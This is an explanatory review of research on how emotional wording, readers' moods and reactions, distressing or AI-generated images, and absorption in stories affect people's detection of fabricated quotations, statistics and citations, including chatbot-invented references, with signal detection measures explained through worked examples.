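# How the emotional appeal of content affects whether people notice fabricated evidence

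## What detecting fabricated evidence means and how it is measured

Fabricated evidence is invented or altered material that someone offers as proof of a claim, such as a made-up quotation or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Readers can rarely trace every item to its source, so they judge it partly by whether the surrounding content moves them, reads easily, sounds familiar or supports their values. Research on how emotional appeal affects detection draws mainly on the psychology of misinformation, a field that grew quickly after the 2016 US presidential election. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) counted over 4,000 scientific articles on false news since then. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a newer source of fabrications. They generate text by predicting likely sequences of words, so they can produce plausible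 references to papers that don't exist.

US rules on research misconduct distinguish fabrication (making up data or results) from falsification (changing or omitting them), as Resnik and Hosseini (2026) explain in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*. The term "fabricated evidence" covers both, because a reader faces much the same task with either. Some made-up illustrations:

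- Quotation: a leaflet prints "We never tested it on children" above the name of a health minister who said no such thing.
- Statistic: an article reports that 71% of nurses plan to resign, according to a survey that nobody ran.
- Citation: a chatbot supports its answer with a paper by two real researchers, in a real journal, under a title neither of them ever used.
- Image: someone posts a computer-generated picture of a collapsed bridge as a photograph of yesterday's earthquake.

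Invented citations are the easiest of these to count. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes an early test in which Walters and Wilder had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and looked up all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%, often by putting real authors' names on made-up titles. Those models are long out of date, but invented references still reach print. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) cites a count of more than 4,000 in studies published between January 2023 and February 2026, and Resnik and Hosseini describe one journal article in which 19 of the 29 references did not exist.

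Noticing that evidence is fabricated is different from deciding whether the claim it supports is true. Exercise may well relieve depression even if the trial cited for it never took place, and a reader who accepts the claim for other reasons can still miss the fake trial. Noticing fabrication is also different from recognising machine-written text, which people do about as well as chance. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports 50–52% accuracy across six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged self-descriptions. That figure has little bearing on fabricated evidence, since a chatbot can cite a real paper correctly and a person can make up a statistic.

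### What "emotional" can mean

The term "emotional resonance" covers anything that makes content move, absorb or please a reader. Experimenters have studied at least five different things under that name, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

Emotional wording is a property of the item, and researchers can measure an item's tone before the main experiment. For *Good news or bad news?*, a study of what teenagers share online, 40 high-school students rated 60 headlines on scales from very negative to very positive and from very calm to very excited. The researchers then kept 20 true and 20 false headlines, half of them positive and half negative. Such ratings reflect the topic as well as the wording, since a headline about a dying child is negative however soberly it is phrased. To isolate the wording, an experimenter has to write the same claim in two ways.

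A reader's mood before seeing an item may be unrelated to it, whereas the reader's reaction is a response to it. Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, measured both. They asked 422 people in Austria how strongly they had felt each of 26 emotions over the past few days, then showed them 24 true and false headlines about COVID-19 and asked how much anger, anxiety, sadness or joy they felt after each one. Mood had no reliable association with how well people told the true headlines from the false. False headlines drew more anger than true ones, and much of that anger seems to have come from people who had recognised the headline as false. A strong reaction can therefore result from detection as well as hinder it, and a correlation between feeling and belief is not enough to show which happened.

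The fourth is absorption in a story. The events of a narrative can occupy a reader's attention and feelings so fully that the reader gives its details little scrutiny, even if the prose is plain. The last is agreement with the reader's values. Content is congenial when it fits a reader's values, identity or hopes, and uncongenial when it conflicts with them. Even a dry table of figures can please someone because it helps their side. Political experiments usually test beforehand which party a headline favours, then compare that with each participant's politics. The same headline is then congenial to some participants and uncongenial to others, so its wording cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

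### Two ways for a fabrication to get through

Suppose an experimenter shows a reader a mix of genuine and fabricated items and asks whether each one is genuine. The reader can accept a genuine item (a hit), reject a genuine item (a miss), reject a fabricated item (a correct rejection) or accept a fabricated item (a false alarm). These names come from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a signal from noise. "False alarm" is an awkward name here because it refers to believing a fabrication.

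The theory assumes that each item seems true to the reader to some degree. Genuine items seem truer on average, but some fabrications seem truer than some genuine items. The reader accepts any item that seems truer than a certain cut-off. A reader can therefore accept a fabrication because they see little difference between genuine and fabricated items, or because their cut-off is low.

Gawronski, Ng and Luke, in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, give the standard formulas for the two quantities. H is the share of genuine items that the reader accepts, and FA is the share of fabricated items that the reader accepts:

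d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 60% into 0.25 and 80% into 0.84, while 40% and 20% become −0.25 and −0.84. Discernment, d′, is zero for a reader who accepts fabricated items as often as genuine ones. The acceptance threshold, c, is how convincing an item must seem before the reader accepts it. It is negative for a lenient reader and positive for a strict one.

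A reader might accept 80% of genuine items and 40% of fabricated ones when the content is congenial, and 60% and 20% when it is uncongenial. For the congenial items, d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.09, and c is −0.5 × (0.84 − 0.25), or about −0.29. The last row of the table shows a second, less able reader for comparison.

| Reader and items | Genuine accepted | Fabricated accepted | Discernment (d′) | Threshold (c) |
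|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader, congenial | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| First reader, uncongenial | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Second reader | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

The first reader distinguishes genuine from fabricated items equally well in both cases, but accepts twice as many fabrications when the content is congenial. When the content is uncongenial, the reader applies a stricter threshold and wrongly rejects 40% of genuine items instead of 20%. If half the items are genuine, the reader judges 70% of all items correctly in both cases, so overall accuracy does not reveal the shift in threshold.

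The second reader also accepts 40% of fabrications, but because of weaker discernment, which is less than half the first reader's. This reader has no leaning towards belief or doubt. Researchers who show people only fabricated items cannot distinguish this reader from the first one judging congenial material. Many claims that emotion or agreement "makes people fall for" false content rest on the share of false items accepted, which is ambiguous unless researchers also measure how often people accept genuine items.

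A low threshold for accepting evidence can be reasonable. If only 5 in every 100 items are fabricated, the first reader judges 79 of the 100 correctly at the lenient setting and 61 at the strict one. Leniency becomes a problem when fabrications are common or when accepting even one does serious harm.

Gawronski and colleagues define partisan bias as this kind of gap, a lower threshold for congenial than for uncongenial information. A later review, *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), separates the gap from a person's overall threshold. The first reader's thresholds, −0.29 and +0.29, average to an overall threshold of zero, but the gap between them is about 0.59. So a person can have no general tendency to believe or to doubt and still treat welcome and unwelcome evidence very differently. The formulas don't show why the gap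 exists. A lower threshold for congenial items could come from wishful thinking or from what the reader already knows.

### Scores that mix the two up

Many published studies use simpler scores, such as the number of right answers. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that two people can get the same score this way even if one believes everything and the other believes nothing.

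A more common method is to have people rate each item on a scale and subtract the average rating of false items from that of true ones. This difference can change even when discernment does not, because a general rise in doubt does not always lower both averages equally. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) demonstrate this in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. They simulated people using a seven-point scale and held discernment constant by fixing the true separation between genuine and fake items at one standard deviation. The difference score was 0.997 when the simulated raters spread their answers evenly over the scale, 1.184 when they were more conservative, and 2.180 when they mostly answered 1 or 7.

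Higham and colleagues instead recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is based on the order of the ratings. This is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one. Across the same three cases, it changed by only 0.019.

The choice of score has changed conclusions about real programmes. Bad News is an online game meant to make players resistant to fake news. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, which found that, in all but two cases, the game made players readier to call news false without making them better at telling which news was false. The matter is still open. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) also used signal detection, on 33 experiments with 37,025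 participants, and found that such games and videos do improve discrimination.

### Suspicion, checking and reliance

Even a perfect measure of discernment covers only readers' verdicts, and readers can also make mistakes before or after reaching one. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish three things that studies of AI users often conflate. Suspicion, which they call skepticism, means recognising that an AI response may be inaccurate or may need checking. Checking, or verification, means testing the response against at least one other source. Reliance means letting the response affect a decision.

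Doubting evidence, checking it and rejecting it can each occur without the others. A student may doubt a chatbot's reference but use it anyway because the essay is due in an hour. Another may drop the reference on a hunch without looking it up. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish attempted checking from successful checking, which matters for invented citations. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* examined 176 references from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and found that 35 were fabricated. Of those, 33 had a DOI, the permanent code that links to an article online, and 21 of the 33 DOIs worked but led to unrelated papers. Someone who clicks such a link and sees only that a journal's page loads has tried to check the reference but has not discovered that it is fabricated.

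Participants in misinformation experiments usually answer some version of "How accurate is this headline?" on a short scale. Their answers measure none of the three directly. For example, three people might give a false headline the top rating for different reasons. One never considered that it might be false. Another had doubts, searched, and found an unreliable website that repeated the story. The third had doubts but did not bother to search. The rating doesn't distinguish between them. Low ratings are also ambiguous, since a person may have spotted an error or may simply dislike the conclusion.

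Ratings can also be a poor guide to what people would share. In four experiments with 2,423 participants, Gawronski and colleagues found that people could tell true statements from false ones to a considerable extent when asked to judge them, but a statement's truth had little effect on whether they would share it.

Asking people whether something is accurate also prompts them to consider its accuracy. In ordinary cooperative conversation, people seldom assess whether something is true unless prompted, according to research that Blanchard and colleagues cite. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that the question itself may have raised discernment in the studies they pooled. Accuracy ratings therefore show more about how well people can judge accuracy when asked than about what they do when reading for another purpose.

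Better measures include logging whether someone opens a source or revises an answer, though few of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured suspicion itself. Lühring and colleagues asked people to write down their first thought about each headline before rating it. The words "bullshit", "fake" and "nonsense" appeared far more often after false headlines. These responses recorded suspicion in participants' own words, but after the first few headlines participants knew that an accuracy question was coming.

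### How well people separate true news from false

Pfänder and Altay provide the broadest baseline. They pooled 303 effect sizes from 67 publications, in which 194,438 participants in 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. On average, people rated true news 1.12 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), a large effect, and 298 of the 303 estimates showed higher ratings for true news. The 1.12 figure is Cohen's d, the gap between two average ratings divided by their typical spread. It is close to the d′ of 1.09 in the worked example only by coincidence.

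Pfänder and Altay tested whether people more often doubted true news or believed false news. They calculated how far the average rating of true news was from a perfect rating, then subtracted the same distance for false news. In the worked example, this gives +20 percentage points for uncongenial items, where people wrongly rejected 40% of genuine items and wrongly accepted 20% of fabricated ones, and −20 for congenial items. Across the real studies, they found a small positive difference of 0.32 standard deviations (0.24 to 0.39), meaning that people doubted true news somewhat more than they believed false news.

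Both results use average ratings, so the objection from Higham and colleagues applies to them. Pfänder and Altay could not calculate d′ and c for most of the studies, but the main findings also held on those measures where individual answers were available. In the 22 articles with individual answers, about 80% of the 42,074 participants rated true news above false news, 59% leaned towards doubt, and 35% leaned towards belief.

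The finding on discernment looks solid, but the evidence for a lean towards doubt is weaker. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) applied signal detection to 256,337 verdicts from 11,561 Americans and found no overall lean. Participants judged 68.5% of true headlines and 67.2% of false ones correctly. Different answer scales may explain part of the disagreement. In Pfänder and Altay's data, the lean was 0.51 in studies with a four-point scale and only about 0.22 in those that asked for a yes or no. It was also more than twice as large for headlines shown with a picture and an opening line, as on Facebook, as for headlines shown as text alone, and it depended heavily on whether the news suited the participant's politics.

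The choice of false items also matters. Most researchers take theirs from fact-checking websites. In three of the pooled papers, researchers instead collected headlines as outlets published them and had people judge them soon afterwards. Those participants, all in the United States, showed less discernment than the average and leaned towards belief. Fact-checkers may tend to pick stories that are easier to recognise as false. If so, the main figure of 1.12 somewhat overstates readers' discernment.

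The baseline is only approximate for fabricated evidence. With a few exceptions, Pfänder and Altay excluded studies in which researchers had made up the false items or altered true ones, and those studies are the closest to an invented quotation or a changed figure. False news also tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted than true news, and people may use those traits to spot it. A fabricated citation with real authors and a dull title lacks these traits. A headline also stands alone and is itself the claim being judged, while a fabricated statistic usually appears in an argument that the reader is following for some other reason.

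*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* comes closer to measuring whether people detect fabricated evidence. Participants saw three headlines a day for two weeks, and each headline was randomly shown in its original form, paraphrased, or with false information inserted. On a five-point scale, they rated the headlines with false information 2.63 on average and the others 3.61. The difference is about 0.86 standard deviations by Pfänder and Altay's formula, compared with their average of 1.12. Some trials had a time limit, which narrowed the gap by roughly a quarter of a point.

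## How emotional wording and readers' feelings affect belief in false claims

In experiments reported in *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people believed false claims less when the wording was emotional. Many researchers and technology companies assume that emotional content makes false claims more believable, and the paper describes how Google has shown millions of people videos that warn them about emotional manipulation. Other studies have found that people in an emotional state believe more false news. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers varied or measured different things.

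One theory is that strong feelings make readers deliberate less. Psychologists often contrast quick, intuitive judgment with slower, effortful thinking. In this theory, a strong feeling supplies an immediate answer, so the reader doesn't go on to consider whether the source is real or the figure plausible. Careful thinking generally helps people tell true news from false, so the theory predicts that emotion lowers discernment.

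Readers may instead treat their feelings as evidence of whether a claim is true, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. They would then accept claims that make them feel good more readily than claims that make them feel bad, without necessarily becoming better or worse at telling true claims from false ones.

Emotional wording may also make readers suspicious. Those who have read many exaggerated stories written in an excited style may distrust the next one for its style alone. If so, rewriting a claim in more emotional words should lower their belief in it, even if the claim is true.

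More than one of these effects can occur at once. For example, lurid wording might make readers suspicious but also alarm them, making them less likely to think the suspicion through.

### Mood and reliance on feeling

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, looked for signs that emotion replaces deliberation. They asked 409 online participants how strongly they currently felt each of 20 emotions, then had them rate the accuracy of 20 political headlines, half of them true, on a four-point scale. For 16 of the emotions, including pride and excitement as well as fear and hostility, people who felt the emotion more strongly were worse at telling true headlines from false ones. This counts against the affect heuristic, since pleasant and unpleasant feelings were associated with the same kind of error. The four exceptions were feeling interested,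 determined, alert and attentive, which have more to do with concentration than with emotion.

The association was large. In the researchers' statistical model, the average rating of false headlines was 0.50 points above the bottom of the scale among participants with the least negative emotion and 1.45 points above it among those with the most. For positive emotion, the figures were 0.34 and 0.96. Ratings of true headlines hardly varied with mood.

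Careless answering could produce a similar pattern. Most participants reported little emotion, averaging 2.19 on a five-point scale, so someone clicking at random would seem unusually emotional and would also rate true and false headlines alike. Martel and colleagues reply that inattention cannot explain why feeling attentive or interested showed no such association. This is only partly convincing, because people probably already rate themselves as fairly attentive, so random clicking would not raise those scores.

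A more serious problem is that Lühring and colleagues designed their study to repeat Martel and colleagues' and found no reliable link between mood and discernment. Of the same 20 emotions, only feeling jittery or afraid went with higher ratings of false headlines, and neither was reliably associated with discernment. The comparison isn't exact, because Lühring and colleagues used headlines about COVID-19 and their Austrian participants were mostly left-leaning. They also asked about mood over the past few days, and noticed only later that Martel and colleagues had asked about the present moment. A passing mood could affect judgment without showing up in answers about several days.

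Martel and colleagues also ran four experiments with a total of 3,884 participants. They told one group that many people believe emotion leads to good decisions and asked them to judge headlines by relying on emotion rather than reason. Another group received the opposite advice, and three of the experiments had a control group that received neither. Belief in false headlines, rated on a six-point scale, averaged 1.32 points above the minimum in the emotion group and 1.20 in the control group, an increase of 0.12 points, or about 10%. Belief in true headlines did not change reliably.

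The evidence that relying on emotion harms discernment is weaker. The emotion group did slightly worse than each of the other two, but the difference across all three groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). The fourth experiment, which used a different recruitment service, found essentially no effect, perhaps because fewer participants followed the instructions. People told to rely on reason did no better than the control group, who were given no advice. The control group already reported relying heavily on reason, so the advice may have changed little.

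These instructions changed how people judged the headlines, but the headlines were no more emotional in one group than in another, so the experiments don't show that emotional content makes readers less careful. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, a risk that Martel and colleagues acknowledge. Even in the emotion group, participants rated false headlines 2.32 on average, between "probably false" and "possibly false".

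### Reactions to a headline

In the first study in *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news* (Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2022), 998 people each saw 16 political headlines, half of them false. They said whether each headline described a real event and picked the face icons that matched their reaction, choosing from anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They reported at least one emotion for 69.3% of headlines, about as often for false ones as for true.

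People were more likely to believe a headline, true or false, when it stirred some emotion in them. Converted into odds, the results imply that when readers felt something, their odds of believing a true headline were about 3.3 times as high, and their odds of believing a false one about 4.2 times as high. In signal detection terms, most of this looks like a lower threshold for accepting any headline, with a smaller loss in the ability to tell true from false. Bago and colleagues point out that even this loss may be an artefact, because belief in true headlines was already fairly high and had less room to rise.

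It is also unclear whether emotion causes belief or belief causes emotion. A reader who thinks a senator took a bribe has much more reason to be shocked than one who thinks the story is invented.

Anger was an exception, because people who felt angry about uncongenial headlines showed better discernment, though there was no clear difference for congenial ones. Disgust was associated with poorer discernment, as was happiness about uncongenial headlines. The associations of fear, sadness and surprise with discernment were too weak to be reliable. Sadness was, however, associated with greater belief overall, which the affect heuristic does not predict for an unpleasant feeling.

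Bago and colleagues tested whether calming people down improves their judgment, as it should if feelings cause mistakes. They tried two standard techniques on 1,007 people. One group aimed for a detached, objective attitude (reappraisal), another tried not to show any feelings they had (suppression), and a control group did neither. Taken together, the techniques had no clear benefit. Suppression looked slightly helpful in an unplanned comparison, so the researchers tested it again on 3,001 people and then on 3,032. Neither study found an effect on people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, nor did a pooled analysis of the suppression experiments (6,702 participants).

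Suppression therefore looks useless as protection against false headlines, but feelings could still affect whether people believe them. Bago and colleagues asked participants to behave so that an observer could not tell what they felt, and someone can hide anger without being any less angry. The test of reappraisal, which aims to change the feeling itself, had only 338 participants. The researchers also did not separately measure whether either technique reduced emotion.

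### The same claim in plain and emotional words

Phillips and colleagues wrote two versions of each claim to separate wording from content, one plain and one with added negative emotional language. A made-up pair in this style would be "The council will close two libraries" and "Heartless council rips two libraries away from children".

Their first two experiments used claims that fact-checkers had found false. The researchers randomly varied which version of a claim people saw and whether they saw a fact-check before rating it. Participants rated on five-point scales how true the claim was and how much they agreed with it, and the researchers averaged the two ratings to measure belief. Belief was 4.1% lower for the emotional versions in the first experiment (1,005 participants) and 9.8% lower in the second (1,002 participants).

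The effect was more consistent than it appears from those percentages. Among people who saw no fact-check, the drop was about a third of a point in both experiments (0.33 and 0.36). The percentages seem to include people who did see one, for whom the wording mattered much less. Fact-checks lowered belief in the emotional versions by 41% less than in the plain versions in the first experiment, and by 32.9% less in the second. Readers already doubted the emotional versions, so their ratings were closer to the bottom of the scale and had less room to fall.

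For a third test, Phillips and colleagues reanalysed earlier data from 509 people who had judged 32 headlines, half of them true, each in a plain or an emotional version. Belief was 7.5% lower for the emotional versions. On a six-point scale, emotional wording lowered belief in false headlines by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.14, so the gap between true and false widened. But this gap is a difference between average ratings, and Higham and colleagues showed that such scores can change even when discernment does not.

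The benefit also depends on how much of the news is true. At these rates, once true headlines outnumber false ones by more than 2.5 to 1, emotional wording reduces total belief in true headlines more than total belief in false ones. Phillips and colleagues think most people probably see more true content than false, and they warn that campaigns against emotional language could make readers distrust accurate reports.

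Emotional wording lowered belief by an average of 0.22 points across the three experiments, but the effect varied widely between claims, with a standard deviation of about 0.27. If the effects follow a bell curve, emotional wording would raise belief for roughly one claim in five. The researchers tested too few claims to work out which kinds those are.

The second experiment also tested whether readers' doubt comes from the feeling that the words arouse or from the words themselves. It included five pairs of claims whose two versions had differed clearly in negative emotion when other people rated them beforehand, and five pairs whose versions had not. In the discussion, Phillips and colleagues write that readers were, if anything, more sceptical of the pairs with the greater emotional difference, but in the results they report that the drop in belief was 66.6% smaller for those pairs. The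 coefficient is consistent with the results section. It is +0.16, while the effect of emotional wording is negative, so a greater emotional difference went with a smaller drop.

Emotional language therefore lowered belief even when it hardly changed the emotion ratings, and lowered it less when it changed them more. That pattern fits the warning-sign account. It also hints that the feeling itself may increase belief, but the evidence for this is limited to ten pairs of claims that also differed in content. The emotion ratings are ambiguous too, because participants were asked how a statement made them feel, but the accompanying explanation told them to rate the emotion it communicated.

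Phillips and colleagues then looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The researchers scored the language of 58,358 notes with software that estimates how positive or negative a text is. As the negative share of a note rose from about 7% to 60%, the predicted chance of a "helpful" rating fell from 63% to 49%. As the positive share rose from about 1.5% to 16%, the chance fell from 58% to 54%. These are correlations, and the analysis did not take into account that calmly written notes may cite better sources. A "helpful" rating is also only a rough measure of belief.

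Among the posts that the notes addressed, those with more emotional language got more engagement. Predicted retweets rose from 2,281 for posts at the 10th percentile of negativity to 3,047 for posts at the 90th. Emotional wording may thus make a claim less believable but still help it spread. Anger in particular may make people less careful about what they share. In *Feeling angry makes people more likely to share news from low-credibility sources*, Dolan (2026) reports a study in which angry people acted more impulsively and paid less attention to a source's credibility.

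### How the results fit together

In the first two experiments by Phillips and colleagues, participants who reported more negative feeling believed the false claims more, as Martel and colleagues would predict. But participants as a group believed the emotionally worded versions less than the plain ones, and their mood did not change the effect of the wording. Both experiments used only false claims, so the link with mood could reflect either a greater readiness to believe claims in general or a weaker ability to tell true claims from false ones.

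Emotional reactions to a headline are hard to interpret because the same feeling can come from believing a claim or from recognising that it is false. Lühring and colleagues found that false headlines caused the most anger among the people who were best and worst at telling true from false, and less among those in between. This curve explains only about 2% more of the variation than a straight line, but the pattern is plausible. Someone who believes an invented story about vaccine deaths may be angry with the manufacturer, while someone who realises it is invented may be angry with whoever spread it.

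Participants who held more false beliefs about COVID-19 reported more anger at true headlines and slightly less at false ones. The more anxious a false headline made people, the more accurate they thought it was.

Bago and colleagues found that anger went with better discernment only for uncongenial headlines. This may be because readers who see an invented smear against their own party are likely to be angry because they reject it. But anger doesn't generally show that a reader has detected a false claim, as Bago and colleagues also cite research from South Korea in which anger went with poorer discernment of claims about COVID-19.

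Readers may also need to be asked to judge a claim before they treat lurid wording as a warning sign. Phillips and colleagues directed people's attention to accuracy or helpfulness, and someone scrolling through a feed may not see such wording as a reason for doubt. But this cannot explain why the studies conflict, since Martel and colleagues and Bago and colleagues also asked about accuracy.

Someone who invents a statistic can avoid the warning sign of emotional wording by writing plainly. "One in nine school lunches contained lead" has no emotional adjectives, but it would frighten many parents. A small experiment described in PsyPost's *Negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* comes close to this case. Its 62 participants judged 32 short political statements, half of which the researchers had made false by subtly altering factual details. Negative emotion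 was associated with higher trust in both true and false statements, which again suggests a lower threshold for believing claims.

People may also be influenced by what they read even when they are suspicious of it. PsyPost's *Neurocognitive study finds emotional news impacts social judgments* describes a study of 30 people in which emotional headlines influenced participants' opinions of the people in the headlines, even when participants distrusted the source.

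### Emotional images

*The Emotion-Induced Belief Amplification Effect* (Vlasceanu, Goebel and Coman, 2020) reports that distressing images slightly raised belief in the statements they accompanied. In the first experiment, 102 people rated 42 factual statements, half of them false, such as the myth that using a phone while pumping petrol can start a fire. They then saw each statement again with a distressing image, a milder image or a blank screen, and later rated all the statements again without images. Belief rose in every condition, as it tends to when people see a claim repeatedly, but it rose most after a distressing image, by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 6.1 after a milder image and 5.2 after a blank screen. In a second experiment with 100 new participants, the increases were 7.6, 5.2 and 4.0 points respectively.

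The distressing images raised belief by about 2.4 points more than the milder ones did. This extra rise did not differ reliably between true and false statements, so the images seem to have made people more willing to accept statements in general, without affecting how well they told true from false. Other people had rated the two kinds of image as equally good representations of the statements, so the distressing ones probably did not seem to be better evidence. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the distressing images made the statements easier to remember, but they did not test this. Participants may also have been less suspicious of the images because, while looking at them, they were answering questions such as whether the scene was indoors or outdoors rather than judging accuracy.

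An image can make a claim more convincing without being emotional. King-Nyberg's thesis describes research in which a photo related to a claim made people more likely to judge the claim true, even though the photo offered no evidence for it. This effect may not extend to news. In the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled, people were more skeptical of news with pictures, but no better or worse at telling true news from false.

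In those experiments the image was added to the claim, but an invented photograph is itself fabricated evidence. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) paired 20 AI-generated images with false headlines they had written, and 20 real photographs with true headlines. The 212 participants believed the false headlines more when they found the image realistic and when they thought it provided strong evidence. How much the image surprised them made no difference. The researchers did not measure how upsetting or moving the images were, so the study can't show whether emotion adds to the effect of realism.

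Participants were poor at telling true headlines from false ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated their belief at 4.81 on average for the true headlines and 4.14 for the false ones. Looking closely at the images may have helped a little. A new group, who rated their belief without first assessing the images, averaged 4.78 for the true headlines and 4.41 for the false ones. Guo and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the effect was small and came from comparing two separate experiments.

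### Doubt that fades

Readers may not stay suspicious of emotional wording. Phillips and colleagues measured belief almost immediately, whereas Xiaoyu Zhou and colleagues waited weeks in *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (*Communication Research*, 2025). Zhou's team used headlines that began with words such as "Shocking!" or "Warning!". Zhou, Tan and colleagues had already presented the idea at a psychology conference in *The Immediate Suppression and Delayed Persuasion of Health Information* (2022).

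In the first of five experiments in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025), 503 people rated health headlines such as "Smoking may bring lower back pain", either alone or after the word "Shocking!". They believed the sensational versions less. When they rated the headlines again 54 days later, without the sensational openings, their belief in those claims had risen. The same happened in a second experiment after two weeks. The pattern also appeared when people read a full article under the headline, and it extended to related statements the headline had not mentioned. Both the initial drop and the later recovery were of medium size across the five experiments.

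Zhou and colleagues explain this as a sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warnings on fake news, describes the process: people remember a message but gradually stop connecting it with their reason for disbelieving it. Here that reason would be the sensational opening. Weeks later, a reader might remember the claim that smoking causes back pain but forget that it came from a headline that looked like clickbait.

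Belief might also have risen because the off-putting word was gone, since people in the first experiment judged a plain headline at the second session. Another experiment makes that less likely, because belief still rose among participants who saw a reminder of the original headline, including its sensational opening. But this result also fits poorly with the sleeper effect. If doubt had faded because people forgot the cue, seeing it again should have brought some of the doubt back. Petrova notes that the sensational opening may instead have made the claim more memorable. Seeing the claim a second time could also have raised belief.

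The recovery shows only that the initial disadvantage of sensational headlines shrinks, not that they end up more convincing than plain ones. The participants were Chinese and the claims concerned health, so the results may differ for political news or for readers elsewhere. The claims were also true, because the researchers did not want to plant false beliefs, so it is unknown whether doubt about an outright fabrication would fade in the same way.

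## How absorption in a story affects noticing false details

A plainly written story can absorb readers without the lurid wording that makes them suspicious. Psychologists call this absorption "transportation". *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) defines it as an experience in which attention, emotion and mental imagery concentrate on the events of a narrative. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) introduced the usual measure, a questionnaire with 15 statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers rate each statement from 1 to 7, so total scores can range from 15 to 105.

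Green and Brock suggest that absorbed readers may be less able to object to a false detail, because they temporarily lose touch with some of what they know about the real world. They may also be less willing, because stopping to analyse a claim would interrupt the story. A nurse reading a thriller might pass over a drug dose that she would query at work, either because her training doesn't come to mind or because she wants to keep reading. Green and Brock draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people at first believe whatever they read and need extra effort to disbelieve it.

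Researchers no longer think that absorbed readers lose all awareness of the real world. Green and Appel describe evidence that attention rises and falls during a story, and a study in which people who were more absorbed also thought more about themselves and the real world. These findings make it less likely that absorbed readers are simply unable to recall what they know.

### Circling false notes

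The most direct evidence comes from Green and Brock's second experiment, in which 69 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story about a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. The students answered questions about their beliefs and how absorbed they had been. At the end of the session, the researchers asked them to go back over the story and circle any "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or did not make sense.

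The more absorbed half of the students circled 4.1 passages on average, compared with 10.5 for the less absorbed half. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the sample was small and individual counts ranged from 0 to 48, so a few students who circled many passages could account for much of it. Students who generally enjoyed thinking hard circled no more passages than the others.

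These counts don't measure how well readers spotted errors. Green and Brock planted no false details, and they had adapted the story from a true account in a book by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland, so many of the circles may have marked things that really happened. The absorbed readers objected less and seem to have accepted details more readily, but the experiment can't show whether they were worse at telling true details from false ones. The students also did the circling on a second pass, after being told to look for faults, so the result doesn't directly show what they missed while absorbed in the story.

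It is also unclear whether absorption made readers less critical. Green and Brock measured absorption in this experiment and tried to manipulate it, with little success. They told some students to imagine themselves as the victim's older sister, some to read attentively, and some to look for words too hard for a fourth-grade reader. Average absorption scores were 73.9, 70.7 and 65.0 respectively, but the difference was not statistically significant. Several students in the last group said they had tried to look for hard words but got caught up in the story. The instructions had no reliable effect on circling either.

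The link therefore rests on differences that the students brought with them or that arose as they read, and noticing false details could have reduced absorption. A student who found something implausible on the second page may have stopped being absorbed for that reason. Green and Appel write that when readers' own experience contradicts a story, they may become critical, which disrupts their absorption. A theory described in *Aesthetic Experience of Representational Art* likewise treats absorption as a result of finding a story coherent. Alternatively, students who simply disliked the story may have given it low absorption scores and then circled a lot of it.

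Green and Brock dropped the circling task from their third experiment for lack of time and gave no circling results for their fourth. Later researchers have used the task, but there seems to be no direct replication of its link with absorption, with or without planted errors.

### Changing how absorbed readers are

Green and Brock succeeded in manipulating absorption in their fourth experiment, which used a milder story about a boy and his dog stranded on the ice. This time they had participants confirm that they understood their instructions. Students who looked for difficult words had an average absorption score of 59.0, compared with 63.8 for those who read normally.

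People rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with values that the story implied, such as the idea that a person should lay down their life for their best friend. Agreement averaged 4.86 among those who read the story normally, 4.65 among those who looked for difficult words as they read, and 4.50 among those who had not read it. Reducing absorption seems to have reduced the story's influence. This fits the first three experiments, where more absorbed readers gave answers closer to what the murder story implied.

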